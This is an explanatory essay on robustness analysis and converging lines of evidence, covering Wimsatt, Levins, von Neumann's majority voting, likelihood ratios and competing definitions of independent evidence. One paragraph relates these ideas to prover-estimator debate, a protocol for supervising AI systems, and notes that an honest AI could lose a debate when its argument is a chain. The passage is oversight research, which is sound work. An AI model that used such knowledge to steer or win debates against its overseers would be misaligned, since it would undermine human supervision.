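# Robustness Analysis and Converging Lines of Evidence in Science, and Whether They Supply the Stable Arguments AI Debate Needs

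## What is robustness analysis, and where did the idea come from?

Robustness analysis means checking whether a conclusion holds across several different ways of reaching it, and finding where it stops holding. Physicists do it when they measure the same constant with unrelated experiments, economists when they rerun a calculation under different assumptions, and ecologists when they compare several simplified models of one population. Philosophers of science have written about it under this name since the early 1980s. They agree that scientists value it but disagree, sometimes sharply, about how much evidence it provides.

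A simple example is measuring the distance between two of the pyramids at Giza. A surveyor can lay a metre-stick end over end, time a laser pulse, or use a satellite photograph of known scale. Any of these can go wrong. The stick may be worn, the laser's timer may run slow, or the photograph may have the wrong scale. But a worn stick doesn't affect the laser's timer. If the three methods give the same distance to within a metre or so, the surveyor has better reason to trust the figure than a hundred passes with one stick would give, since a worn stick produces much the same wrong answer every time. The obvious explanation for the agreement is that the pyramids really are that far apart. But if the surveyor had used the laser reading to set the scale of the photograph, those two methods would agree even if the laser were wrong. Most disputes about robustness concern cases where it is much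 harder to tell whether something like this has happened.

### The idea before 1981

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt traced the idea to Aristotle, who valued having several explanations of one phenomenon. Wimsatt also remarked that scientists and philosophers had nearly always discussed it only in footnotes and asides.

In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840), the English polymath William Whewell named one version of the idea the "consilience of inductions", literally a jumping together. Consilience occurs when a generalisation from one class of facts coincides with a generalisation from a different class, and Whewell took it as a test of the truth of the theory in which it occurs. Newton's gravitation was one of his examples. Astronomers had inferred the force from the way the moon and planets disturb one another's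 motions, and the same force then accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the earth's axis that had seemed unrelated to those disturbances. This kind of agreement is broader than agreement on a number, because one theory covers facts of quite different kinds.

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar point about argument in general in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868). He criticised Descartes for replacing the many-sided argumentation of the medieval schools with a single thread of inference that often depends on inconspicuous premises. Peirce thought philosophy should copy the successful sciences and trust the number and variety of its arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. Its reasoning should form a cable rather than a chain, because a chain is no stronger than its weakest link, while the fibres of a cable can be very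 slender if they are numerous and "intimately connected". Wimsatt pointed out that a long chain of uncertain steps is in fact less reliable than its weakest link. Peirce did not require the fibres to be independent of one another, which is the condition that has troubled later writers most.

Psychologists came to the idea because they cannot check a test of sociability against sociability itself, only against other tests that have their own faults. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods and setting out all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose a psychologist measures sociability and diligence, each by questionnaire and by colleagues' ratings. If people who score high for sociability on the questionnaire also get high ratings for it from colleagues, the measures have convergent validity. But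 if the questionnaire's sociability score correlates just as closely with its diligence score as with colleagues' ratings of sociability, the questionnaire may be picking up respondents' tendency to tick whatever flatters them. A measure has discriminant validity when it distinguishes traits that really are different.

Wimsatt counted convergent validity as a form of robustness, and saw discriminant validity as a safeguard against agreement that comes from the method rather than the trait. According to Wimsatt, Campbell and Fiske found very few constructs in the social sciences that did well on both. Campbell also held that every instrument has only a fallible causal connection with the thing it measures, which is why using several is worthwhile. This contradicted a view then popular, that a quantity is whatever a given instrument measures. On that view, two instruments measure two different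 quantities, so they cannot agree or disagree about one.

The word "robust" entered the discussion from ecology, in Richard Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Levins wanted to understand species that evolve and interact in changing environments. He estimated that a faithful model might need a hundred simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Nobody could solve the equations or make sense of the solution, so he worked with simple models, giving up precision to keep realism and generality.

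A simple model is false somewhere, though, and the modeller may not know whether a result comes from the essentials or from the simplifications. Levins compared this with reading a map. Everyone knows that places which touch on the map touch on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only paper fibres. With a mathematical model of a population, it is harder to tell when one is studying features of the model rather than of the population. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but differ in their simplifications. A result that follows from all of them is a robust theorem. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote, in what has become the most quoted sentence on the subject.

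His main example of success concerned the range of conditions in which a species can live. His example of failure is worth telling for its own sake. It is the proposition that species with a high intrinsic rate of increase have smaller average populations. Levins noted that it can be derived from the standard logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population, r its intrinsic rate of increase and K the number that the environment can carry. It also holds in a quite different model with many predator and prey species and no K at all. Here, then, were two models in agreement. But Levins traced both results to one feature of the mathematics: a high r speeds up the growth of a small population and also speeds up the crash of one that has grown too large. Nobody had intended the second effect when defining r, and it may or may not occur in nature. If one adds a term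 −px to the logistic equation, for losses to some outside predator, the result can reverse. The population now settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. Levins called the theorem fragile and declined to assert it as a biological fact.

### The four steps

Wimsatt had learned the term from Levins, and he wrote his 1981 paper for a volume in honour of Campbell. He proposed that the modellers, the experimenters and the psychologists were all doing variants of one thing, and he described it as a procedure with four steps:

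1. Analyse a variety of independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for whatever is invariant, that is, whatever stays the same in their results.
3. Determine the scope of the invariance: the range of processes over which it holds and the conditions on which it depends.
4. Explain the cases where it fails.

Much of the value of robustness analysis comes from examining where results differ, but informal appeals to "converging evidence" usually stop after the search for what stays the same. If two instruments really are pointed at the same object and give different readings, the difference must come from how each instrument interacts with the object, and an investigator who traces it also learns about the instruments. Similarly, when a model's result fails after one assumption is changed, the modeller learns that the result depended on that assumption. Houkes,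 Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, a handbook survey of the debate over models, observe that such negative findings can be as valuable as positive ones, or more so.

Wimsatt argued that all variants of robustness analysis serve to distinguish the real from the illusory, and features of the world from artefacts of how someone observed it. People take a table to be real because the edges they see roughly coincide with the edges they feel, and few illusions could deceive sight and touch in the same way at once. He suggested that seventeenth-century philosophers relied on the same idea when they attributed shape and size to objects themselves, and colour and taste to the perceiver, since more than one sense can detect shape but only sight can detect colour.

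A case that Wimsatt took from Campbell shows how the criterion can miss something real. To sharpen satellite pictures of Mars, technicians combined many images, so that random noise averaged out and anything that stayed in the same place grew stronger. This made the surface of Mars clear but erased its moon Deimos, which was never in the same place twice and so was treated as noise. The scientists could adjust the program to bring Deimos back only because they already knew it was there.

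So failing to be robust under one procedure does not show that a thing is unreal, and being robust does not prove that it is real. Eronen's *Robustness and Reality* defends a weaker form of the criterion that allows for this. Scientists at a given time are justified in believing that something exists to the extent that they can detect, measure, produce or derive it in a variety of independent ways, or use it to explain things. Justification comes in degrees and can change, even if existence does not. Scientists have far better grounds for believing in electrons now than they had in the late nineteenth century, and better grounds for believing in water molecules than in the Higgs boson.

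Wimsatt called robustness analysis a heuristic, meaning a useful method that takes little effort but fails in systematic ways. He worried most about what he called illusory robustness, in which investigators assume on little evidence that their methods are independent when the methods actually share a source of error.

Wimsatt's paper became the reference point for later work, but people now also use "robust" to mean simply "sturdy", as when they describe aircraft, power grids or social networks. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, which reprinted the paper, Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) therefore proposed "solidity" for the general idea and kept "robustness" for invariance under several at least partly independent derivations.

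### Models, measurements and inferences

Even in this narrower sense, the term covers quite different practices. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warned that some deserve more trust than others, and that people who fail to distinguish them will use an argument for one kind to defend another that it does not support. Three of his kinds come up constantly.

Model robustness, which Woodward called derivational robustness, is the agreement of several idealised models on a result. The standard example is the Volterra principle in predator-prey modelling, which states that a poison that kills predators and prey in proportion to their numbers will leave more prey and fewer predators than before. The original derivation assumed, among other things, that the prey have nowhere to hide. Lehtinen recounts in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that later modellers let the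 prey take cover and derived the same result, so the principle does not depend on that false assumption. They showed this without collecting any data on animals, which makes the method attractive but also causes most of the suspicion about it.

Measurement robustness is the agreement of several experimental or observational methods, each of which adds new data. According to Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, the best-known case is Avogadro's constant, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Physicists obtained compatible values from experiments that had little in common, and philosophers have treated this agreement as decisive grounds for believing that molecules exist. If they didn't exist, it would be a strange coincidence for such different experiments to agree.

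Another kind of robustness is that of an inference to changed assumptions, where the data stay fixed and only the analysis varies. Economists learned to worry about this from Edward Leamer's *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983). Leamer mocked his colleagues for seeing themselves as agricultural experimenters, who put fertiliser on randomly chosen plots and compare the yields. Economists can seldom assign anything at random, so their conclusions depend on choices about which other influences to allow for. Leamer used the death penalty as his example. In 1975 Isaac Ehrlich had published statistical evidence that executions deter murder, and other researchers then showed that the finding depended on which variables and observations were included. Leamer varied the assumptions systematically and found that the inference was not robust, because analysts with different prior convictions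 could find a deterrent effect, or none, in the same data.

Each practice holds something fixed and can't detect errors in it. A reanalysis uses the same data, so if the police recorded the murders badly, every version of the calculation will be affected. A family of models usually shares a core assumption, which may be false. This is one reason Eronen denies that model robustness is a special case of the agreement between methods of detection. Different kinds of measurement tend to have less in common, though they usually share something.

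According to Houkes and Vaesen in *Robust!*, Woodward also argued that when a conclusion holds under several sets of assumptions, this justifies believing it only if those sets exhaust the possibilities, which in practice they never do. The exercise is still useful because it can expose a hidden assumption that all the analyses share, which somebody might then test. Requiring the sets to be exhaustive seems too strict for ordinary scientific practice, since three ways of measuring a distance do not exhaust the possible ways either, yet their agreement is still some evidence, and how much is a question about probability.

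### Hypotheses, odds and independent errors

A hypothesis is a claim that may be true or false, for example that a certain well contains more arsenic than the law allows. Its probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident someone should be in it, given what they know. Its odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4.

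Evidence changes the odds, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of getting that piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a chemical test comes out positive for 80 per cent of contaminated wells and for 20 per cent of clean ones. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 4. The rule for updating is

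new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

so a positive test takes the odds from 1 to 4 up to even, a probability of 0.5. A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds where they were, because the result would be equally likely either way.

Now a chemist runs a second, equally accurate test of a different type, and it is also positive. If its errors are independent of the first test's, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the probability to 0.8. But suppose that false positives nearly always come from dirty sample bottles, and the chemist used the same bottle for both tests. If a dirty bottle caused the first positive, it would also cause the second, whatever is in the well. After the first positive, the chemist should expect another under either hypothesis, so the second result hardly changes the odds.

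Methods are independent in the relevant sense when their errors are independent. Their results can still be correlated. When one good thermometer reads high, another usually does too, because both respond to the temperature. Kuorikoski and colleagues require that, given that the result holds, or given that it does not, whether one method gets the right answer makes no difference to the probability that another does. Probability theorists call this conditional independence. Someone who already knew the true temperature would learn nothing about the second thermometer's error from the first one's.

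*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gave the idea of robustness a new use in a protocol for supervising AI systems. An honest AI can be counted on to win under this protocol only when its argument does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. People might use such debates to check answers they cannot judge for themselves if the arguments for scientific claims are mostly cables, in which separate lines of evidence support the same conclusion. If they are mostly chains, in which every step must hold, an honest AI could be right and still fail to win.

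## Why should several independent routes be more reliable than one?

Wimsatt quantified Peirce's contrast between chains and cables using two formulas from reliability theory. Engineers use this branch of statistics to calculate how often a machine will break down from how often its parts do.

### Chains and alternatives

Take a single derivation with m steps, where a step is either the choice of an assumption or the application of a rule. Each step goes wrong with probability p, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The derivation succeeds only if every step does. The first step is right with probability 1 − p, the first two are both right with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on, which gives

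probability that the derivation succeeds = (1 − p)^m.

If each step has a 5 per cent chance of error, a ten-step derivation has about a 60 per cent chance of being free of errors, and a hundred-step derivation has a 0.6 per cent chance. Cutting the error rate to 1 per cent raises the hundred-step figure to 37 per cent, but at any fixed error rate above zero the probability falls towards zero as the derivation grows. The conclusion can still be true when a step is wrong, as when a pupil makes two slips that cancel out, so these figures are lower bounds on the probability that it is true.

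Now suppose that there are m separate derivations of the same result, that each fails with probability p, and that one success is enough. The result is left without support only if every derivation fails, so

probability that all of them fail = p^m.

If five independent routes each fail half the time, all five fail about 3 per cent of the time, so a set of alternatives is more reliable than its best member.

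Real arguments combine chains of steps with parallel routes, and Soler and colleagues suggest treating Wimsatt's scheme as a building block in larger structures. Suppose that each of five independent routes is a ten-step chain with a 5 per cent chance of error at each step. Each route fails about 40 per cent of the time, but all five fail together only about 1 per cent of the time.

Adding connections to a theory does not always add independent routes, however. Suppose a psychologist defines "grit" as the score on a questionnaire and uses grit to predict exam results. Grit is then only another name for the score, so predicting through grit is the same as predicting from the score directly, and it cannot correct a bad questionnaire. Wimsatt borrowed the term "peninsular" for concepts like this, which connect to the rest of a theory at only one point. He complained that philosophers lumped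 them together with true alternatives as "redundancy" and disapproved of both.

### Greek and Babylonian theories

Wimsatt used the formulas to criticise the ideal of a theory that derives everything from a few axioms. He took his terms from a lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman distinguished a Greek tradition in mathematics from a Babylonian one (*The Character of Physical Law*, 1965). Euclid, Feynman's example of the Greek tradition, arranged all the theorems of geometry under a small set of simple axioms. Babylonian students worked through many examples and learned many theorems and the connections between them, without settling which came first. Feynman compared this kind of knowledge to a bridge with more members than it needs, so that if some drop out, one can reconnect it another way.

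Feynman thought physicists had to work like Babylonians because their laws are probably only partly accurate. When something turns out to be wrong, a physicist who happened to choose the right axioms may have to change just one. With other axioms, the whole set may collapse "because they all lean on that one thing that fails", and nobody can tell in advance which axioms are the right ones to choose.

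Wimsatt asked what would happen if a Euclidean tidied a Babylonian theory by striking out every assumption that follows from the others. Derivations would get longer, because results that had served as starting points would need proofs. Alternative routes that started from the deleted assumptions would disappear. If three separate three-step derivations support a result, with the usual 5 per cent chance of error per step, each derivation fails 14 per cent of the time, and all three fail 0.3 per cent of the time. If the tidying leaves only one derivation, with eight steps, that derivation fails 34 per cent of the time. The old and new theories have exactly the same consequences, and they would be equally good for someone who never made mistakes.

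An assumption that follows from the axioms can still add reliability, because it may be true even if one of the axioms is false, and it may have evidence of its own. But if the only reason to believe it is that it follows from the axioms, keeping it on the list doesn't make anything more reliable.

One of Feynman's own examples is the law of gravitation, which he stated in three ways. In Newton's version, each body pulls on every other with a force that depends on the distance between them. In the field version, every point in space has a number called the potential, which depends only on the potential close by and the mass at that point. Bodies accelerate in the direction in which the potential changes fastest. In the third version, a planet going from one place to another in a given time takes the path that minimizes a certain quantity calculated over the whole path. The three versions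 are mathematically equivalent, although they sound like different theories, so if one is false of the planets, all are. Deriving an orbit in all three ways would expose a slip in the algebra, but it would not help show that gravity really behaves like this.

Feynman valued the three versions for another reason. They suggest different guesses about laws still unknown. When Einstein guessed that gravity, like light, could not act instantly, Newton's version became hopelessly awkward, while the other two adapted neatly.

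The conservation of angular momentum is a better example of a result with several supports. A line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and Newton proved this from the assumption that the force on the planet points towards the sun. For many bodies, the total area swept out in a given time, with each body's area weighted by its mass, also stays constant. Newton's laws turned out to be wrong for atoms, where particles do not follow orbits, yet experiments show that angular momentum is conserved there too. A physicist who had believed the principle only because of Newton's proof would have had to give it up. Feynman concluded that laws often extend beyond the range of their derivations, and that physicists should not take the derivations too seriously.

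### How a contradiction stays local

In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a theory contains both a statement P and its denial. P implies "P or the moon is made of cheese", and combining that with the denial of P implies that the moon is made of cheese. A single inconsistency would therefore make a theory worthless. But Wimsatt thought that most or all of the scientific theories he knew contained inconsistencies, usually because strong evidence supported each of several assumptions that could not all be true. Scientists kept using these theories and ran into trouble only close to the conflict.

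His explanation was that independent support keeps the damage from a contradiction from spreading. Results that depend only on the conflicting assumptions lose their support, and so do the results that depend only on them. A result with other support survives, and so do the results that depend on it. If every path leading away from the contradiction passes through such a result, the rest of the theory is safe.

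Wimsatt offered this only as a possible mechanism, and he knew of nobody who had formalised or simulated it. It plausibly explains how far doubt should spread, but it doesn't solve the logical problem, because anyone who uses both P and its denial as premises can still prove anything.

Redundancy also makes faults easier to find. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that scientists test the parts of a theory by calculating one quantity in several ways. If two calculations disagree, at least one of the hypotheses behind them is false, and a further calculation that shares only some of those hypotheses can narrow down which. A theory with only one path to each result doesn't allow this check. Wimsatt compared a richly connected theory to a car designed for easy diagnosis and repair, and thought theories should be designed at least as well as cars.

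### When a route gives the wrong answer

The formula p^m fits a set of backup generators because one working generator is enough, and a failed one is easy to spot because it produces no power. An argument or an instrument, however, often fails by giving a false answer that looks just like a true one. If five independent methods are each wrong half the time, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is right, but when they disagree, the investigator does not know which.

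The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with failures of this worse kind in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He imagined a machine made of simple components that are either on or off and could stand for electrical relays or nerve cells. Every component misfires with a small probability ε, independently of the others. Von Neumann acknowledged that it would be much more realistic to let the misfires depend on one another, but he chose the simpler case. In a long calculation, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss.

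His remedy was to run three copies of the machine and feed their outputs into a "majority organ", a component that passes on whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability η, then exactly two are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η) and all three with probability η³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³.

An error rate of 10 per cent falls to 2.8 per cent. An error rate of 50 per cent stays at 50 per cent, however many times one repeats the vote. The difference from Wimsatt's parallel formula is easy to see with five independent routes that each answer yes or no:

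| Each route is wrong | All five are wrong | At least three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.03% | 6% |
| 50% of the time | 3% | 50% |
| 60% of the time | 8% | 68% |

The middle column applies when one success is enough and people can recognise it. The right-hand column applies when they have to go by the majority, and adding routes that do worse than chance then makes the majority less reliable. Wimsatt cited von Neumann for the principle that adding alternatives always increases reliability. The principle holds for backup generators, but von Neumann's own construction works only under stricter conditions.

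One of these conditions concerns the majority organ, which is itself a component and may misfire. If the copies are right, the organ can still spoil the answer. Taking this into account, the probability of a wrong output is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Von Neumann calculated what happens when such votes are taken one after another. If ε is 8 per cent, the error settles at roughly 10 per cent. If ε is one in six or more, each vote brings the result closer to a coin toss. His general proof, which covered any network without loops, required ε to be below 0.73 per cent. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, whom von Neumann thanked for discussions in 1951, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he had been trying to build a reliable computer out of units that were right only slightly more than half the time. Von Neumann's limit of one in six rules that out if the computer uses three-input majority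 organs that are no more reliable than its other components.

The scheme also needed far too many components to be practical. Each further step in the calculation tripled the number, so a calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10^76. Von Neumann therefore designed a second scheme, in which a bundle of wires carries each message. If at least 93 per cent of the wires are on, the message is yes, and if at most 7 per cent are on, it is no. With components that misfire 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 per cent of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 only a few times in ten billion. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. This second scheme also required shuffling the wires at random between stages, because otherwise errors could become correlated and reinforce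 one another.

Von Neumann could use identical copies because he was guarding against random misfires and not against faults in the design.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Majority voting also ignores how plausible the claim was to begin with. So does the parallel formula, which can therefore give contradictory results. Suppose someone has five arguments for a claim, each with an even chance of being sound. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least one is sound is 97 per cent. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so the claim is at least 97 per cent probable. But an opponent may have five arguments against the claim that individually look just as good, and the same calculation makes its denial 97 per cent probable too. The mistake is to treat the failures as independent, when a false claim would make every argument for it unsound.

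The way out is to consider separately what would happen if the claim were true and what would happen if it were false, and this is what likelihood ratios do. Call the claim H and two results E₁ and E₂. If the results are conditionally independent, the probability of getting both when H is true is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H),

and the same holds with "H is false" in place of H. Dividing the one equation by the other shows that the likelihood ratio of the two results together is the product of their separate ratios. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use this proof to show why a further independent result always helps. If both ratios are greater than 1, their product is greater than either.

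Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 100, and five methods each give a positive result for 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Each positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If all five are positive and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243. The odds become 243 to 100, a probability of about 71 per cent. But if the last four results just repeat the first, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability is only about 3 per cent.

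Of 100 true claims and 10,000 false ones, about 59 of the true claims and 24 of the false ones would pass all five tests. A false claim very rarely passes all five, but there are so many false claims that they make up nearly a third of the claims that pass.

Disagreement also counts for more than it would in a vote. With these methods, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.7, or one seventh. Four positive results and one negative therefore have a combined ratio of about 12, which gives the claim a probability of about 10 per cent, although a majority vote would accept it.

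These calculations depend on knowing how often each method goes wrong, and small mistakes in those estimates compound. If the methods give a positive result for 45 per cent of false claims instead of 30, each ratio is 2, the product is 32, and the final probability is 24 per cent instead of 71. A chemist can measure a test's error rate by trying it on wells whose contents are known, but a geologist trying to explain a single mass extinction has no solved cases to check against and has to estimate the rates by judgement.

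Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, objects that conditional independence is too easy to obtain. Hudson argues that once we assume a claim is true, an experiment and a trivially altered repeat of it count as independent. A scientist could then raise the support for the claim as high as it can go by running the same experiment again and again, which would be absurd. But assuming that the claim is true does not make the repeats independent. A worn metre-stick errs in the same direction each time, even for someone who already knows the distance. As Hudson also says, repeats share causes that have nothing to do with whether the claim is true, and this is why they fail the condition. The objection does count against anyone who multiplies likelihood ratios without checking for such causes.

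The results must also bear on the same claim. Suppose one study finds that a drug lowers blood pressure, another that it reduces damage to the arteries of rats, and a third that people who take it live longer. These studies measure different things, though all three could be described as evidence that the drug works. If the claim is that the drug prolongs human life, each likelihood ratio has to be worked out for that claim. If many drugs lower blood pressure without prolonging anyone's life, the ratio for the first study would be close to 1, however well the researchers carried it out.

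## What must "independent" mean?

Multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only when results are independent, and philosophers have defined "independent" in at least six ways. The definitions mostly agree about easy cases, such as the worn metre-stick and the laser, but differ on whether two good thermometers are independent and whether a second reading from an old instrument can be stronger evidence than a first reading from a new one.

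### Different procedures and different assumptions

Under the most familiar definition, two methods are independent if they depend on different physical processes. The philosopher Ian Hacking used this idea in 1983 to explain why biologists trust what they see through microscopes. If the same structure appears under several kinds of microscope that work by "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", they are unlikely to have all produced the same artefact.

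This definition deals well with a fault inside one instrument, such as a distorting lens, but it misses faults that arise before the instrument is used. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that a substance which could turn harmless pneumococcus bacteria into virulent ones was DNA. Stegenga and Menon count six lines of evidence in the 1944 paper. The evidence included the substance's chemical composition, which was roughly that of DNA, and its absorption of ultraviolet light, which also matched DNA. An enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated the substance, while enzymes that break down protein did not. These procedures have little physics in common, but all six used material purified in the same way. Critics suspected that some protein had survived the purification and was the real cause, since the chemical tests of the time could miss as much as 5 per cent protein.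 The claim turned out to be true, but while that suspicion stood, the six results gave it much less support than six independent results would have.

The philosopher Sylvia Culp compared assumptions instead of machinery, requiring that the techniques not all use the same theoretical presuppositions to interpret the raw data. This requirement catches the problem with Avery's evidence if the purity of the sample counts as an assumption. Taken strictly, however, it would disqualify nearly every set of techniques, because any two share some theory. Stegenga and Menon therefore count only shared assumptions that might well be wrong. Two microscopes can both depend on wave optics and still count as independent, because nobody seriously doubts wave optics.

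Even results that share no doubtful assumption can fail to add up. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective who finds a blond hair and a drop of type A blood, both certainly the murderer's. Half the suspects come from La Jolla in California. With 100 suspects, their percentages give these numbers:

| | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 30 | 20 |
| Type A blood | 30 | 20 |
| Blond with type A blood | 10 | 20 |

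The blond hair alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent, and so does the type A blood alone. Together they lower it to 33 per cent. Examining a hair and typing blood have no doubtful assumption in common. The probability falls because every blond suspect from elsewhere has type A blood, while only a third of the blond suspects from La Jolla do. The example is contrived, and Stegenga and Menon do not suggest that science is full of such cases. But it means that a scientist can't establish independence by inspecting the instruments alone.

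### Why good instruments should agree

Probability theory has a simpler definition. Two results are independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other, or

P(E₁ and E₂) = P(E₁) × P(E₂).

This is unconditional independence, since it assumes nothing about whether the claim is true. It explains why repeating a test becomes less useful. After nine identical results, a chemist can predict the tenth and learns little from it. Some philosophers have therefore proposed that a set of evidence is more varied the less each piece helps predict the others.

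If the claim H guarantees both results, a short proof shows that this kind of variety helps. The probability of H given both results is then P(H) divided by P(E₁ and E₂). Among pairs of results with the same individual probabilities, those that are less likely to occur together therefore make H more probable. But claims seldom guarantee results. Bovens and Hartmann point out in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) that the assumption is unrealistic in medical diagnosis, for instance, where a disease need not produce every symptom.

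It is also wrong to require good evidence to be unconditionally independent, as the thermometer example showed. Stegenga and Menon cite a similar example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson, in which a newspaper and a radio station report the same baseball game. The two reports are strongly correlated because both depend on who won.

One can calculate how large such a correlation should be. Suppose that a claim has probability h. The first method gives a positive result with probability p₁ if the claim is true and q₁ if it is false, the second does so with probabilities p₂ and q₂, and their errors are conditionally independent. Then

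P(E₁ and E₂) − P(E₁) × P(E₂) = h(1 − h)(p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂).

The right-hand side is zero only if the answer is already certain or one of the methods is useless, meaning that it gives positive results equally often for true and false claims. So two such methods can be unconditionally independent about an open question only if at least one of them is useless. For example, if two such methods are each positive for 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, and a claim has even odds of being true, each method will be positive 60 per cent of the time. Unconditional independence would require both to be positive 36 per cent of the time, but they are both positive 45 per cent of the time.

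Unconditional independence also does not guarantee that results which each support a hypothesis will support it more strongly together. Stegenga and Menon describe a patient whose nurse reports that he is receiving drug X, while a machine indicates that he is receiving drug Y. Each drug helps such patients, and whether the patient gets one has no bearing on whether he gets the other. But the two drugs combine into a lethal toxin, so either report alone is evidence that the patient will improve, while both together are strong evidence that he will not.

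### Independence given the claim

Conditional independence, the condition behind the product rule, gives the right answer in all these cases. The newspaper and the radio station meet it as long as their journalists make mistakes separately. The detective's clues don't meet it, because if hair and blood type were independent among the suspects from La Jolla, 36 per cent would have both features, but only 20 per cent do.

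Stegenga and Menon prove that a further result of this kind always raises the probability of the hypothesis, but they warn against expecting too much from the proof. The increase may be very small, so the proof cannot by itself justify inferring from agreement about Avogadro's constant that molecules are real.

They also doubt that experimenters can usually tell whether the condition holds. A scientist would have to know how the results are connected both if the claim is true and if it is false, including connections like the one between hair and blood.

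The second half is especially hard because a claim can be false in many ways. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen granules jiggling in water, and physicists eventually explained that the water's invisible moving molecules were pushing them. Suppose this explanation is false, and that there is then an even chance that living matter moves by itself, making every kind of pollen jiggle, or that all pollen stays still. Any one kind of pollen then has a 50 per cent chance of jiggling. The chance that two kinds both jiggle is also 50 per cent, but conditional independence would require it to be 25 per cent. The philosopher Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, uses this kind of dependence as an objection to defining independent evidence as conditionally independent evidence. The physicist Jean Perrin cited the motion of different pollens as part of the case for molecules,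 so scientists evidently value some variety that is not conditionally independent. Stegenga and Menon find the example compelling, but maintain that conditional independence is a good definition of one kind of independent evidence.

Fitelson's own definition is slightly more permissive. Two results are confirmationally independent with regard to a claim if each supports it to the same extent whether or not one already knows the other. Whether two results meet this definition depends on how we measure support. In the contaminated well example, each positive test multiplied the odds by 4, however many came before it, but the first raised the probability by 30 percentage points and a third would raise it by only 14. If we measure support by likelihood ratios, conditionally independent results are always confirmationally independent too.

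Some conditionally dependent results also count as independent under this definition. Suppose that a first positive test raises the chance of a second from 60 to 90 per cent in contaminated wells, and from 20 to 30 per cent in clean ones. The tests are connected, but the first positive leaves the second's likelihood ratio at 3. The pollen experiments fail this definition too. On the figures above, and assuming that molecules would certainly make pollen jiggle, the first kind of pollen has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the second has a ratio of 1. The second pollen is indeed redundant there, but Schupbach objects that under this definition a partly redundant experiment gets no credit for removing one remaining doubt.

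### Independent reliability

Wimsatt's formula for parallel routes relies on another kind of independence, in which the failure of one method does not change the probability that another fails. This fits the surveyor's stick and laser but fits Brown's experiments badly. After the pollen, Brown suspended mineral dust in water. A fault in the water, the lighting or the way he suspended the particles could have spoiled both experiments, yet the dust was still an important addition to the evidence.

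Bovens and Hartmann used this definition to examine the variety-of-evidence thesis, and built a model in which the thesis is sometimes false. The thesis is that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than less varied evidence. Most scientists and philosophers would accept it without argument.

In the model, a claim H has probability h and an observable consequence C, which occurs with probability p if H is true and with a smaller probability q if H is false. An instrument reports whether C has occurred. The instrument is reliable, and so always correct, with probability r. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whether or not C has occurred. The scientist doesn't know which kind it is. The scientist then gets two positive reports, either from one instrument used twice or from two instruments whose reliability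 is independent.

In their numerical case, h is 0.5, p is 0.9, q is 0.1, and r and a are both 0.2. In 1,000 imaginary investigations, C occurs in 500.

When one instrument is used twice, it is reliable in 200 investigations and reports C twice in the 100 of those where C occurs. In the other 800, the instrument is a randomiser, which gives two positive reports in 4 per cent of investigations, or 32. So 100 of the 132 double positives come from a reliable instrument.

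With two instruments, both are reliable in 40 investigations, which produce 20 double positives. In another 320, one is reliable and the other is a randomiser. C occurs in 160 of these, and the randomiser also gives a positive result in 32 of those. Both are randomisers in the remaining 640, which produce about 26 double positives. So only 52 of the 78 double positives include a reliable instrument.

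C is certain if a reliable instrument reports it and still 50 per cent probable if only randomisers do. This makes C 88 per cent probable after two reports from one instrument and 84 per cent probable after one report from each of two instruments. H is 80 per cent probable in the first case and 77 per cent in the second, so the varied evidence is slightly weaker.

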